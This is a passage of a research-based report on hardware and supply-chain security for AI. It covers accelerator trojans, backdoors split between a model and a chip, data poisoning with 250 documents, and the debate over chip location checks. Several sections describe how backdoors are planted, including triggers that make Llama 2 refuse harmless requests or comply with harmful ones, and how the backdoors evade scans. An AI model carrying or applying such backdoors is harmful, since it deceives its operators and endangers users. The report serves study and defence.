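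A dishonest engineer or a supplier of licensed blocks could add a trojan to the chip's description, and corrupted design software could add one to the layout. *Evil from Within* (Warnecke, Speith and colleagues, 2023) points out that someone could also intercept the files on their way to the foundry, and that one dishonest participant is often enough. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) describes how one foundry employee with access to the files could swap a few standard cells. The rest of the factory would then produce the altered chip as usual. During packaging, someone can also put a fake chip in a real-looking package.

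The first public discussion of hardware trojans was by the US Department of Defense in 2005, according to *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues).

### Triggers and payloads

A trojan usually has a trigger (the condition that activates it) and a payload (the harm it does). Lee and colleagues describe triggers that respond to a rare input value, a sequence of such values or repeated use of the same memory address. The payload might change weights, disturb the clock, leak data or drain a battery.

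Ordinary tests miss a rare trigger because there are too many possible inputs to try. If the trigger is one particular 64-bit number, a tester who tried a billion numbers a second would need about 585 years to try them all. A few trojans are always active, but their effects have to be small or limited to certain inputs, or testers would notice them.

### A backdoor that exists only inside the chip

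A backdoor in an AI model makes it misbehave when its input contains a certain pattern. Attackers usually plant one by poisoning the training data or editing the weights, and a careful operator might find it by examining the stored model. Warnecke and colleagues put the backdoor in the accelerator and left the stored model untouched.

Researchers altered the Xilinx Vitis AI DPU, a commercial accelerator design, and used it to run a system that recognises traffic signs for a self-driving car. They ran the design on a ZCU104 board, which has a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the owner can rearrange after manufacture.

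Manufacturers rarely know which model an accelerator will run, so researchers designed a trojan that does nothing until an attacker programs it. The attacker later copies the model from a car that uses the chip, calculates a few replacement weights and loads them into the trojan, perhaps during a workshop visit or through a remote update.

The accelerator cannot hold the whole model, so it fetches the weights in batches from the board's main memory. The trojan checks each batch's address against a short list and, if it matches, replaces some of the incoming weights before the calculation starts. The weights in the file and in main memory stay correct, so neither a signature on the file nor a fingerprint of the weights in memory would reveal the change.

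The trojan has room for only a few weights, so the researchers looked for the smallest change that would work. They minimised

(errors on normal stop signs) + (errors on stop signs with the pattern) + λ‖δ‖.

Here δ is the list of changes to the weights, ‖δ‖ measures their overall size, and λ sets how heavily the method penalises that size. For a stop sign with the pattern, the method treats the answer the attacker wants, "right of way", as correct.

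When the method penalised the number of changes, two weight changes were enough for a pattern covering 6.25 percent of the image, but both were large. The accelerator stores each weight as an 8-bit whole number on a scale from the smallest weight to the largest, so a large change to one weight can alter how the others are stored. If the weights run from −1 to 1, each of the 255 steps is about 0.0078, and a weight of 0.5 is 191 steps from the bottom. If the backdoor raises one weight to 10, each step becomes 0.043, and 0.5 is only 34 steps from the bottom. Almost every stored number in the layer changes, and the trojan would have to replace more than 43,000 of them. Penalising the total size of the changes produced seven smaller changes that left the other stored numbers unchanged.

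Converting the model to 8 bits also weakened the backdoor, so the researchers changed more weights. With 30 weights changed, the accelerator classified 78.15 percent of stop signs that had the pattern as right-of-way signs. Changing more weights raised this to about 83 percent. Accuracy on ordinary signs stayed at about 94 percent, the same as for the unaltered 8-bit model. The trojan made the circuit 0.24 percent larger and did not slow it down.

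The 30 weights are about 0.069 percent of the final layer, which has about 44,000 weights. Their share of the whole model is far smaller, although the paper gives 0.069 percent as the figure for the whole model.

The experiment shows that the trojan works in a commercial design, but reconfiguring an FPGA in a laboratory is much easier than getting a change into a factory-made chip. The researchers also added the pattern to digital images instead of sticking it on road signs. A real attacker would need access to the supply chain and later to the car, which Warnecke and colleagues consider realistic for states and multinational companies.

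### Splitting a backdoor between the model and the chip

*HAMLOCK* (2025) describes a backdoor for image recognition that works only when an edited model runs on an altered chip. Amgain, Paria and colleagues extended the idea to language models in *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (2026). They assume that a customer gives its model to a supplier that builds a custom accelerator for it, so the supplier can change both the model and the chip.

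The supplier edits the model so that a trigger word puts up to eight pairs of internal values in a certain order. To detect the trigger, the chip only has to compare the values in each pair. If every pair is in the right order, the chip overwrites a few other values with an unusual pattern, which makes the edited model produce the attacker's answer. An ordinary chip never writes this pattern, so the edited model behaves almost normally on ordinary chips.

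One test used a trigger meant to make the seven-billion-weight version of Llama 2 refuse harmless requests. The model refused 9.4 percent of requests containing the trigger on clean hardware and 99.67 percent on altered hardware. The trigger can also be a word the model itself writes, in which case checking users' prompts would not find it. Another version of the attack made two safety-trained models comply with harmful requests about 82 percent of the time.

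Most of the scans tested missed the backdoor. One test, BEAT, caught 93 to 97 percent of the triggered harmful requests when the attack affected the answer from its first token, but only 5 to 12 percent when the attack started 32 tokens later. The circuit was built into an open accelerator design for a model with about 260,000 weights, so the results for larger models presumably come from simulated hardware.

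### Wearing out a chip by swapping wires

*Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (Heidary and Joardar, 2026) presents a trojan that needs no extra circuitry. It relies on addition giving the same result in any order.

Multipliers contain many small circuits called full adders, each of which adds three bits. If the bits are 1, 1 and 0, the sum is 2. If someone swaps the last two wires, the adder receives 1, 0 and 1. The sum is still 2, but a transistor connected to the second input now receives a 0 instead of a 1.

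One common type of transistor ages while its input is 0. It gradually needs a higher voltage to switch, which makes it slower. If one wire carries a 0 for 90 percent of the time and another for 10 percent, swapping them can make a transistor spend nine times as long with an input of 0.

The attacker chooses swaps that make the slowest path through the multiplier age faster. The chip's clock allows a fixed time for each multiplication, and if the signal arrives late, the chip may store a wrong result. Designers leave a margin for normal ageing, so a new chip passes its tests. Errors appear only after the extra ageing has used up that margin.

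The researchers simulated chips made with a 22-nanometre process. After four simulated years, swapping wires in every adder on the slowest path had added 29 percent to the delay of one type of 8-bit multiplier and 48 percent to that of another, compared with normal ageing. When they altered every adder in the first type, 16 percent of all possible pairs of inputs could produce errors.

Those errors lowered accuracy by an average of 51 percentage points for image-recognition networks, 26 for a network that classifies chemical compounds and 14 for a language model. The worst loss was 64 points. The language test had only two answers, so random guessing would score about 50 percent, which limits how far accuracy could fall. Heidary and Joardar expect larger losses on harder language tasks but did not test any.

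Nobody has shown the attack on a physical chip, and the simulation covers only one form of ageing. An operator could probably recover some accuracy by slowing the clock, if they realised the multipliers were causing the errors. The attacker also can't control which answers go wrong, so the attack would suit a saboteur better than someone who wants a particular result.

### Why no test gives certainty

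Trojans are cheapest to find before manufacture, when engineers can simulate the design or prove mathematically that it follows certain rules. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) surveys the use of language models in this work and finds them useful for listing what needs protection, planning tests and writing the rules to check. But the models can invent things, so engineers still need simulations and formal proofs to confirm the results.

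The survey includes a test of NVDLA, an open-source accelerator design from NVIDIA. An AI system planned and wrote 31 test requests to the part that receives configuration commands. That part passed 30 of them on to other circuits without checking whether the sender had permission, and accepted the last one even though its address matched no circuit. Hasan and colleagues do not claim that finished products are vulnerable, because another circuit may check permissions first. The missing check is a design weakness rather than a trojan, although an attacker might exploit either.

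Checking a design cannot reveal a change that someone makes later at the foundry. Designers can try to leave no room in the layout for such a change. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* reports an exercise in which 23 designers in four teams tried to protect 7-nanometre layouts against three attackers. Even the highly optimised layouts had some weaknesses that the attackers could exploit.

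Inspectors can compare a finished chip with its layout by removing its layers and photographing it with an electron microscope. In 2023, Puschner and colleagues tested this on four chips with small deliberate changes. Electronics For You reports that they found every change in the 90-, 65- and 40-nanometre chips, with about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells. They missed some changes in the 28-nanometre chip, which has the smallest parts.

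Dorschel and colleagues studied the same images to find out whether sharper pictures would solve the problem. In the 28-nanometre chip, they found five pairs of cells that do different jobs but have identical patterns of vias, the small vertical connections between layers. In one pair, one cell passes a bit on unchanged and the other inverts it. When the researchers swapped two of these cells in the layout of a small processor, the processor treated every program as if it had the highest privileges. They did not manufacture the altered processor, and more expensive imaging might distinguish the cells. Designers can also avoid easily confused cells with little overhead.

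This kind of imaging destroys the chip, so inspectors can examine only a sample. If an attacker altered one chip in a hundred and inspectors imaged ten, the chance that those ten included an altered chip would be less than 10 percent. X-rays could image a chip without destroying it, but *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) describes this work as at an early stage.

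Testers can instead record a chip's power use or radio emissions, which extra circuitry changes slightly. Many such methods need a chip known to be clean for comparison, which may not exist if the trojan was in the original design. Comparing chips from the same factory does not help if they all contain the same trojan. A very small trojan may also be hard to distinguish from the natural variation between chips. The swapped wires add no circuitry, though testers might expose them by ageing a sample quickly with heat and high voltage.

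A more promising check for some trojans is for an operator to run the same model on chips from different suppliers, or in software, and compare the outputs. In the traffic-sign attack, the model uses the changed weights for every image, so comparing its exact scores should work better than comparing only the sign it chooses. In the attack by Amgain and colleagues, the hardware is meant to act only after the trigger appears, so the test inputs would have to include the trigger. Rounding differences between chips can also hide a small change.

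Lee and colleagues describe chips that have to prove their answers are correct. A simple check for matrix multiplication shows how this can cost less than repeating the work. If a chip returns C as the product of tables A and B, a trusted processor picks a random list of numbers r and tests whether

A(Br) = Cr.

A wrong C is likely to fail the check. For tables of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, the check takes about 50 million multiplications, while recomputing C takes 69 billion. It can detect wrong arithmetic even if the trigger is unknown, but it would miss a trojan that copies secrets and leaves the answers unchanged.

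### The dispute over Supermicro's servers

The best-known report of tampering in the supply chain remains unproven. In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese military operatives had arranged for tiny chips to be added to server boards for Supermicro, an American server maker, while the boards were being made in China. According to the article, which was based on 17 unnamed sources, the chips could interfere with the boards' BMCs and had reached almost 30 companies, including Amazon and Apple.

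Amazon, Apple and Supermicro denied Bloomberg's report in detail, and Apple added that it was not under a secrecy order. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies' denials. Supermicro then hired outside investigators, who tested its boards and reported finding no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a second article with more sources in 2021, but Supermicro rejected that article too.

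In December 2018 the security researcher Trammell Hudson showed that the method is feasible by demonstrating a small implant that changed data travelling between a Supermicro board's BMC and its storage chip. But nobody has publicly produced one of the chips Bloomberg described, which is a serious weakness in a story about so many companies. Even if the story is true, it concerned an extra part on a server board, so it is not evidence of a trojan inside an AI processor.

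There is better evidence that an intelligence agency has altered equipment in transit. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published in 2014 describe how the NSA intercepted network equipment being shipped to its targets, installed implants and sent it on.

### Counterfeit and relabelled chips

Counterfeiters usually want money, not control of an AI model. Osborne warns that counterfeit chips are entering global distribution channels. Repair technicians have opened graphics cards sold as NVIDIA's RTX 4090 and found an older processor with false markings or no processor at all.

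In 2024 a US court sentenced Onur Aksoy to six and a half years in prison for selling counterfeit Cisco network equipment, some of which ended up in hospitals and military systems. Much of the equipment was older or cheaper devices that suppliers in China and Hong Kong had altered to look new.

Relabelling can also hide a valuable chip. In December 2025 US prosecutors described a smuggling operation that evaded export controls by replacing NVIDIA's labels on genuine data-centre GPUs with those of an invented brand. A buyer of such a GPU might get the chip they paid for but no trustworthy record of who had handled it.

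Buyers can reduce the risk by using authorised sellers and checking serial numbers with the manufacturer. But serial numbers are easy to copy, and altered firmware can report a false model name. Measuring memory capacity and arithmetic speed is more reliable, because a weaker processor cannot match the real one.

Attestation is stronger still on chips that support it, such as the H100. The buyer must confirm that the attestation report comes from the chip in front of them, since TEE.fail passed NVIDIA's check with a report from a GPU in another computer. Other proposals identify a chip by tiny physical differences from manufacturing and record each stage of its journey on a blockchain. These methods can show where a chip came from, but none of them would detect a trojan added at the genuine factory.

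## Built-in location checks and the dispute over backdoors

Smugglers have taken large numbers of AI chips to China despite US export controls, and Congress may soon require exported chips to include a way to check their location. In the leading proposal, a trusted server sends the chip a signal and uses the reply time to calculate the farthest away the chip could be. The physics is sound, but a smuggler who extracts the chip's secret key could fool the server. Critics also fear that tracking would open a backdoor. A remote off switch would be far more dangerous than a location check, though, because a location check doesn't let anyone switch a chip off.

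### How the chips reach China

The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 of these chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Together, those chips had as much computing power as one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026.

The estimate is very uncertain because researchers have to guess how much smuggling remains hidden. Indictments and news investigations have revealed more than ten schemes, which together set a minimum. The true total is twice that minimum if half of all smuggling is hidden, and ten times if 90 percent is.

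Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher whom Tavenner interviewed, gives two reasons why smuggling is easy. American companies design most of the chips but have them made abroad, so US officials have little chance to intercept them. A chip may also pass from a server maker to a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and any of these companies can divert it. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records, trade data and company records to trace likely routes, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia.

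In May 2025, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". According to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026), he pointed out that one of the company's Grace Blackwell systems weighs nearly two tonnes. On 3 December 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) says this was the first time he had acknowledged the smuggling.

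Huang also maintained that NVIDIA had complied with export controls (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Both statements could be true, because a chip can be diverted after a lawful sale.

Developers can also get around the controls without smuggling chips. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that Chinese developers were using advanced chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand over the internet. A location check would not detect this, because the chips are where they should be.

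### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* explains that the bill would require high-performance AI chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence that someone had diverted a chip or tampered with it.

The Act lets the Commerce Department choose the mechanism. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the main options as inspections, company attestations and location signals. An attestation here is a company's own statement about its chips, not a report signed by the hardware. The strictest option would require a GPU to send a location signal when it comes online.

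*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the original bill with the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. The later version gives the government and companies much more time.

| Step | May 2025 text | March 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce requires a security mechanism on exported chips | Within 180 days of enactment | Within one year |
| Commerce sets up reporting of failed checks and tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year |
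| Commerce finishes assessing stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Commerce requires stronger mechanisms if they are appropriate | It "shall" do so | It "may" do so, within two years of the assessment |

If the March text became law in December 2026, the basic requirement might not apply until December 2027, and stronger mechanisms might not be compulsory until about the end of 2030. These are the latest dates, and Commerce could act sooner. Rehman, who has no legal training, suspects that industry lobbying lengthened the deadlines but gives no evidence.

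Rehman also objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits, not surprise ones. An owner who knows the date can prepare for it and might borrow chips to replace any that are missing, so an auditor would have to check each chip's identity instead of just counting them.

In July 2026, lawmakers moved the Act and two other chip measures into the annual defence bill. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that China's government had denounced the measures as such a threat. One of the other measures would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as NVIDIA's Blackwell for at least 18 months, and the other would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment.

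Scott endorsed all three on the day of Huang's testimony. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act is much more likely to pass as part of this one than on its own.

A senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill on 8 December, and the House could vote on it that week. The bill includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). It would also make Commerce require licences for remote access to AI chips, which would address the problem that location checks miss. The article does not give the deadlines for tracking, which may have changed since March. As of 9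 December 2026, the Act was not yet law.

### How a reply shows the distance

AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that GPS is an unreliable way to locate a chip because its signals often cannot get through the walls of a data centre and attackers can fake them. The alternative is to place trusted "landmark" servers in data centres around the world and have them send signals, or pings, to the chips.

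A landmark server sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that no other chip has, and sends back the result. The server checks the signature and measures the time t between its question and the reply. If the signal travels at speed v, the chip's distance d cannot be more than

d = (v × t) / 2.

The distance is divided by two because the signal travels to the chip and back. In optical fibre, a signal covers about 200,000 kilometres per second. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres in total, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server.

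Suppose a company in Kuala Lumpur has bought a GPU, and the nearest landmark server is in Singapore, about 300 kilometres away. A signal needs at least 3 milliseconds for the round trip. If someone moves the GPU to Shenzhen, China, the distance grows to about 2,600 kilometres and the round trip takes at least 26 milliseconds. A regulator that requires a reply within 10 milliseconds would detect the move.

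Delaying the reply or sending it by a longer route increases t, so the smuggler can only make the chip seem farther away. To seem nearer, the chip would have to reply before the question reached it, which it cannot do because it doesn't have the random number in advance. Forwarding the question from a computer in Kuala Lumpur to the GPU in Shenzhen doesn't help either, because the signal still has to make the longer journey.

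The server can determine that the chip is inside a circle, but not its exact location or what data it is processing. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the researcher Erich Grunewald explains that officials "can rule out that the chip is further away".

Signal speed and signing time both make the circle larger. Radio signals through air, and laser links between satellites, travel at nearly 300,000 kilometres per second, so a cautious regulator would treat a 10-millisecond reply as proof only that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. The chip also needs time to sign the number, and each millisecond this takes adds 100 kilometres to the radius at the speed of fibre. The server could subtract the usual signing time, but if it subtracts 3 milliseconds and the smuggler's device can sign in 1, the device could be 200 kilometres farther away than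 the server calculates.

The method therefore works less well close to China. Hanoi is only about 150 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a server there could rule out a chip across the border only if the reply arrived within 1.5 milliseconds. Audits may be more practical in such places.

An honest owner's reply can also arrive late because the network is busy. The server can repeat the check several times and keep the fastest reply, since one quick reply is enough. Even so, if network faults made one chip in a thousand fail a round of checks, a system covering a million chips would produce 1,000 false alarms.

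Smugglers could keep their chips offline. The March text therefore requires a report if, after a reasonable time for repairs, a check still cannot confirm that a chip has stayed out of forbidden destinations. The chip may already be in China by then, but investigators would know which buyer to question.

Some chip engineers favour a different check, in which systems regularly confirm that their neighbours are still present. One engineer describes it in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. To evade the check, a smuggler would have to move the whole group together, so it would catch someone who sells a few servers out of a large data centre, but not someone who ships the entire installation to China.

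### How a stolen key defeats the check

The reply time shows how far away the secret key is, which indicates where the GPU is only if the key has never left the GPU. A smuggler who can copy the key might leave a cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur to answer the pings while the GPU works in Shenzhen. The server would receive a valid signature after a short delay, just as it would from an honest owner.

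Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access might extract such keys, and a smuggler has the GPU for as long as they need. TEE.fail extracted Intel's attestation keys using physical access, though it did not break any NVIDIA key. Having to attack every chip separately might make large shipments unprofitable for a smuggler. A firmware flaw that exposed the keys of a whole generation of GPUs through software would make extracting them much cheaper.

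Tee and Happel propose identifying each GPU by a fingerprint of the hardware itself instead of a stored key. In small tests, their method recognised the same GPUs again with up to 100 percent accuracy, but it would have to tell hundreds of thousands apart.

The server could also make the respondent prove that it has a powerful GPU. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, studied timed tests in which a GPU multiplies large tables of random numbers. A cheap computer would be too slow to pass, but the smuggler could have it answer the pings and forward the multiplication to the GPU in Shenzhen. Forwarding adds at least 26 milliseconds over fibre, which the server might not notice in a longer calculation. The paper presents the tests as signs that a GPU is in use and does not claim that they would stop a determined cheat.

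They also point out that current GPUs, including the H100, have no tamper-evident way to record how they are used. Someone who controls the host can reset, forge or suppress the GPU's counters. Tracking software that relies on these counters is therefore useful mainly with honest customers.

### CSET's findings on feasibility and cost

The most thorough assessment is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. In it, Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen compared inspections (in person, by mail and by video), inventory software, and several ways of locating a chip electronically. They asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only pings and in-person inspections met all four requirements.

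The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and in every one, pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections did. This result depends on the simulation's assumptions, including how often smugglers would manage to cheat. The researchers still want inspectors to follow up on suspicious results, because a missing reply does not show what happened to the chip.

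CSET concludes that the United States could introduce location checks at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". The checks would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive. However, the researchers believe that policymakers have paid too little attention to the checks' weaknesses. They do not expect any system to stop smuggling completely, and Tavenner quotes Feldgoise's view that nobody can know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter.

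An earlier study, *Location Verification for AI Chips* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), was more optimistic. It estimated that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. That figure seems to cover much less than CSET's plan, which also needs inspectors and up-to-date records of where each chip belongs.

Keeping records of where each chip belongs may be the hardest part. A quick reply that places a chip near Kuala Lumpur means little unless someone knows the chip is supposed to be there, and chips may change hands several times. CSET recommends making one organisation responsible for knowing each chip's intended location. It also wants an independent, government-approved company to run the servers, because a chipmaker would otherwise be checking on its own customers. The March text allows Commerce to keep a record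 of each exported chip's location and user but does not require it.

### The dispute over whether industry can do it

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor of the Act, says NVIDIA's representatives privately described the Act's measures as technically possible. Newsroom America, relaying an interview with MIT Technology Review, quotes Foster describing their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this." The representatives put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the account.

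In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, publicly called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." They are largely untested at the scale the Act would need, and CSET recommends a testing period before the government settles on one method. But the claim that they may be infeasible is hard to defend, because the bill accepts audits and requires only techniques that are feasible when it becomes law.

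NVIDIA's products also make Foster's account plausible. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their GPUs and can indicate which country the GPUs are in. Faisal reports that on 30 November 2026 NVIDIA said it would require the software for customers outside the United States that are "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs. This shows that NVIDIA can collect location data, but not that its software can prevent a customer from falsifying that data.

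Other critics think tracking is the wrong approach. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale, because chips sit inside servers in complicated installations and their location means little without context. The point about context is good, since a chip's location doesn't show whether someone in China is renting it over the internet. The objection to real-time tracking is weaker, because the Act would allow occasional checks and audits.

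Supporters also sometimes overstate their case. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, calls location checks "proven technology". Delay measurements are well understood, but nobody has shown that they work against smugglers who have physical access to a GPU and a strong reason to cheat. The group argues more convincingly that audits would suit data centres with no internet connection, which cannot answer pings.

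Location checks might also help honest companies. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that owners could use them to show that their chips have not gone to forbidden buyers, which would make it easier to comply with export controls.

### China's accusation about the H20

China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA in July 2025 over the H20, a less powerful GPU designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. Schneier (2025), in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, quotes a report that the regulator had raised "serious security issues". The regulator said unnamed American AI experts had claimed that NVIDIA's chips could reveal their location and be shut down remotely.

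NVIDIA denied this and summed up its position as "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware."

The regulator's statement, as Schneier quotes it, contains no technical evidence. The accusation came nearly three months after Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, so the regulator may have been reacting partly to what American lawmakers wanted future chips to do. The regulator also had a political reason to discourage Chinese companies from relying on American chips.

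NVIDIA's denial is hard to check because the company keeps most of its GPU firmware closed and no test can completely rule out a hardware trojan. But NVIDIA has a strong commercial incentive not to build in a shutdown command, since foreign customers would have little reason to buy a chip that an American company or the US government could turn off.

### Reporting a location and disabling a chip

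A backdoor is a hidden way into a system. A location check that customers know about is not hidden, and it only requires the chip to sign a number, without giving anyone access to the model or the data. A kill switch is a command that stops the chip from working. Geofencing makes a chip stop automatically when it leaves a permitted area.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* claims, in reply to critics, that the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. The clause it quotes provides only that nothing in the bill requires a mechanism that would hinder a chip's operation, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A chipmaker could still add one voluntarily, and Congress could require one later.

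Even a simple location check gives attackers a new target, because the software that answers pings has to accept messages from a network and use a valuable key. A flaw in that software might let an outsider into the server, much as a flaw in NVIDIA's DCGM Exporter let strangers crash a monitoring tool. Designers can reduce the risk by keeping the messages short and having the chip answer only approved landmark servers.

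The central records of which companies own which GPUs, and where, would be another target for foreign spies and thieves. They would also help an attacker locate GPUs of a vulnerable model. Someone who can interfere with a data centre's network could delay its replies to location checks and make an honest operator look like a smuggler. The operator might then face an inspection, but its chips would keep working.

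An attacker who stole the key for signing a kill switch's shutdown commands, or broke into the system that sends them, might stop GPUs at hospitals, banks and AI companies at the same time. Because a few companies design most data-centre accelerators, one compromised system could affect a large share of the world's AI computing. A government could also order a shutdown during a dispute. NVIDIA already has a related power because its GPUs run only firmware it has signed, but operators can decide whether to install an update.

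A kill switch might not work well against smugglers. The chip runs until it receives the command, so a smuggler could block the command or keep the chip offline.

Foster plans to propose a stricter system in the new year, in which advanced GPUs would need a licence to operate. Smugglers could no longer keep a chip running by disconnecting it from the internet, because it would stop when its licence expired. But a fault or an attack that stopped the licensing server from issuing renewals could also shut down honest customers' chips. If each licence lasted 30 days and chips renewed at the last moment, on dates spread evenly over the month, a one-day server failure would stop about one chip in thirty. Chips that renewed two weeks early would all keep working through the failure, but a smuggled chip could also keep running for up to 30 days.

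Linking location checks to a shutdown would also give people more reason to cheat. IAPS lists avoiding remote shutdown among the motives for faking a chip's location. A smuggler who fails an ordinary check may lose a supplier. If the check is linked to a kill switch, the smuggler also loses the use of the chips, and has more to gain from extracting the chips' keys.

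## Securing hardware, software and training data together

A location check can show roughly where a chip is, but not which model is running on it. Most protections for AI systems are similarly narrow. A signature covers a model's files, secure boot covers firmware, and an encrypted link covers the data that crosses it. Some researchers argue that operators have to connect these checks, because an attacker can undo one by attacking a different part of the system. For example, poisoning training data with about 250 harmful documents was enough to plant a backdoor in language models of several sizes, and flawless hardware would run those models exactly as trained. The argument is sound but incomplete, because some of the checks are expensive and many organisations do not use even the cheap ones.

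### The argument for joint security

Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: A Systems Perspective on Compound AI Threats and Countermeasures*, study "compound" AI systems, which combine several models with databases and other tools. They divide such a system into an application layer (the models and databases), a software layer (frameworks, libraries and drivers) and a hardware layer. Their case for defending all three together runs roughly as follows:

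1. Each layer works correctly only if the layers beneath it do.
2. A check in one layer covers only part of the system, so an attacker in another layer can undo it or get around it.
3. An attacker needs only one way in, and can combine weaknesses in several layers.
4. A user therefore needs evidence about every layer before relying on an answer, and the evidence has to show that all the layers belong to the same system.

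Defences for one layer depend on the security of others. In *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design*, Xuan, Xuan and colleagues (2026) designed a way to encrypt and check the data an accelerator keeps in external memory. They assume that the chip is secure and exclude power and radio side channels and attacks on the model. These assumptions are normal for a paper about memory, but a customer who buys such a chip still needs someone to verify them.

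GPUBreach showed that an attacker can get around a check of a model's weights by altering a mathematics library, which ruins the model's answers but leaves the weights correct. Smith and Ingram describe another way around a check in Keras, a framework for building models. Newer versions have a safe mode that blocks code hidden in a model file, but Keras still loads files in the old format with the old, vulnerable code, so these files can get past the safe mode.

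Combining attacks can also reduce the access an attacker needs. Banerjee and colleagues give the example of an attacker who times a chip's work to learn a model's architecture. The measurements are noisy because the attacker does not know when each step starts, but a malicious software package on the same machine could signal those moments. Several of their combinations are hypothetical, but *Cascade* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) later showed that a software flaw and bit flips together could get a harmful request past the filters meant to stop it.

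Evidence about every layer can never be complete, because nothing beneath the chip can provide evidence about its circuits and no test rules out a hardware trojan. Joint checks therefore reduce what a customer has to take on trust but do not eliminate it. Banerjee and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers have no agreed way to score the severity of attacks across layers, so the argument gives no basis for deciding which layer to secure first.

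### How 250 documents planted a backdoor

A language model gains most of its knowledge in pretraining, by learning to predict the next token in vast amounts of text, much of it from the public web. Anyone can publish text there, so an attacker can try to plant a backdoor by posting poisoned documents that link a trigger, such as an unusual phrase, to the behaviour the attacker wants.

Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, randomly mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the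 training data. The documents taught each model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

The researchers detected gibberish by its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that a language model gives to the n tokens of the text. If three tokens have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, as if the model had chosen among four equally likely tokens each time. Gibberish scores much higher than ordinary prose. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size, but 100 documents were not enough for the attack to succeed.

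| Weights in the model | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The attack worked about equally well on all four model sizes, although the poisoned share of the training data was more than 20 times smaller for the largest model than for the smallest. Earlier work had assumed a poisoned share of 0.1 percent, which for the largest model would be about 155,000 documents of the same length.

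In fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to a task, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data. In one test, the team taught a Llama model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. One likely reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so more of it does little to correct what the model has learned.

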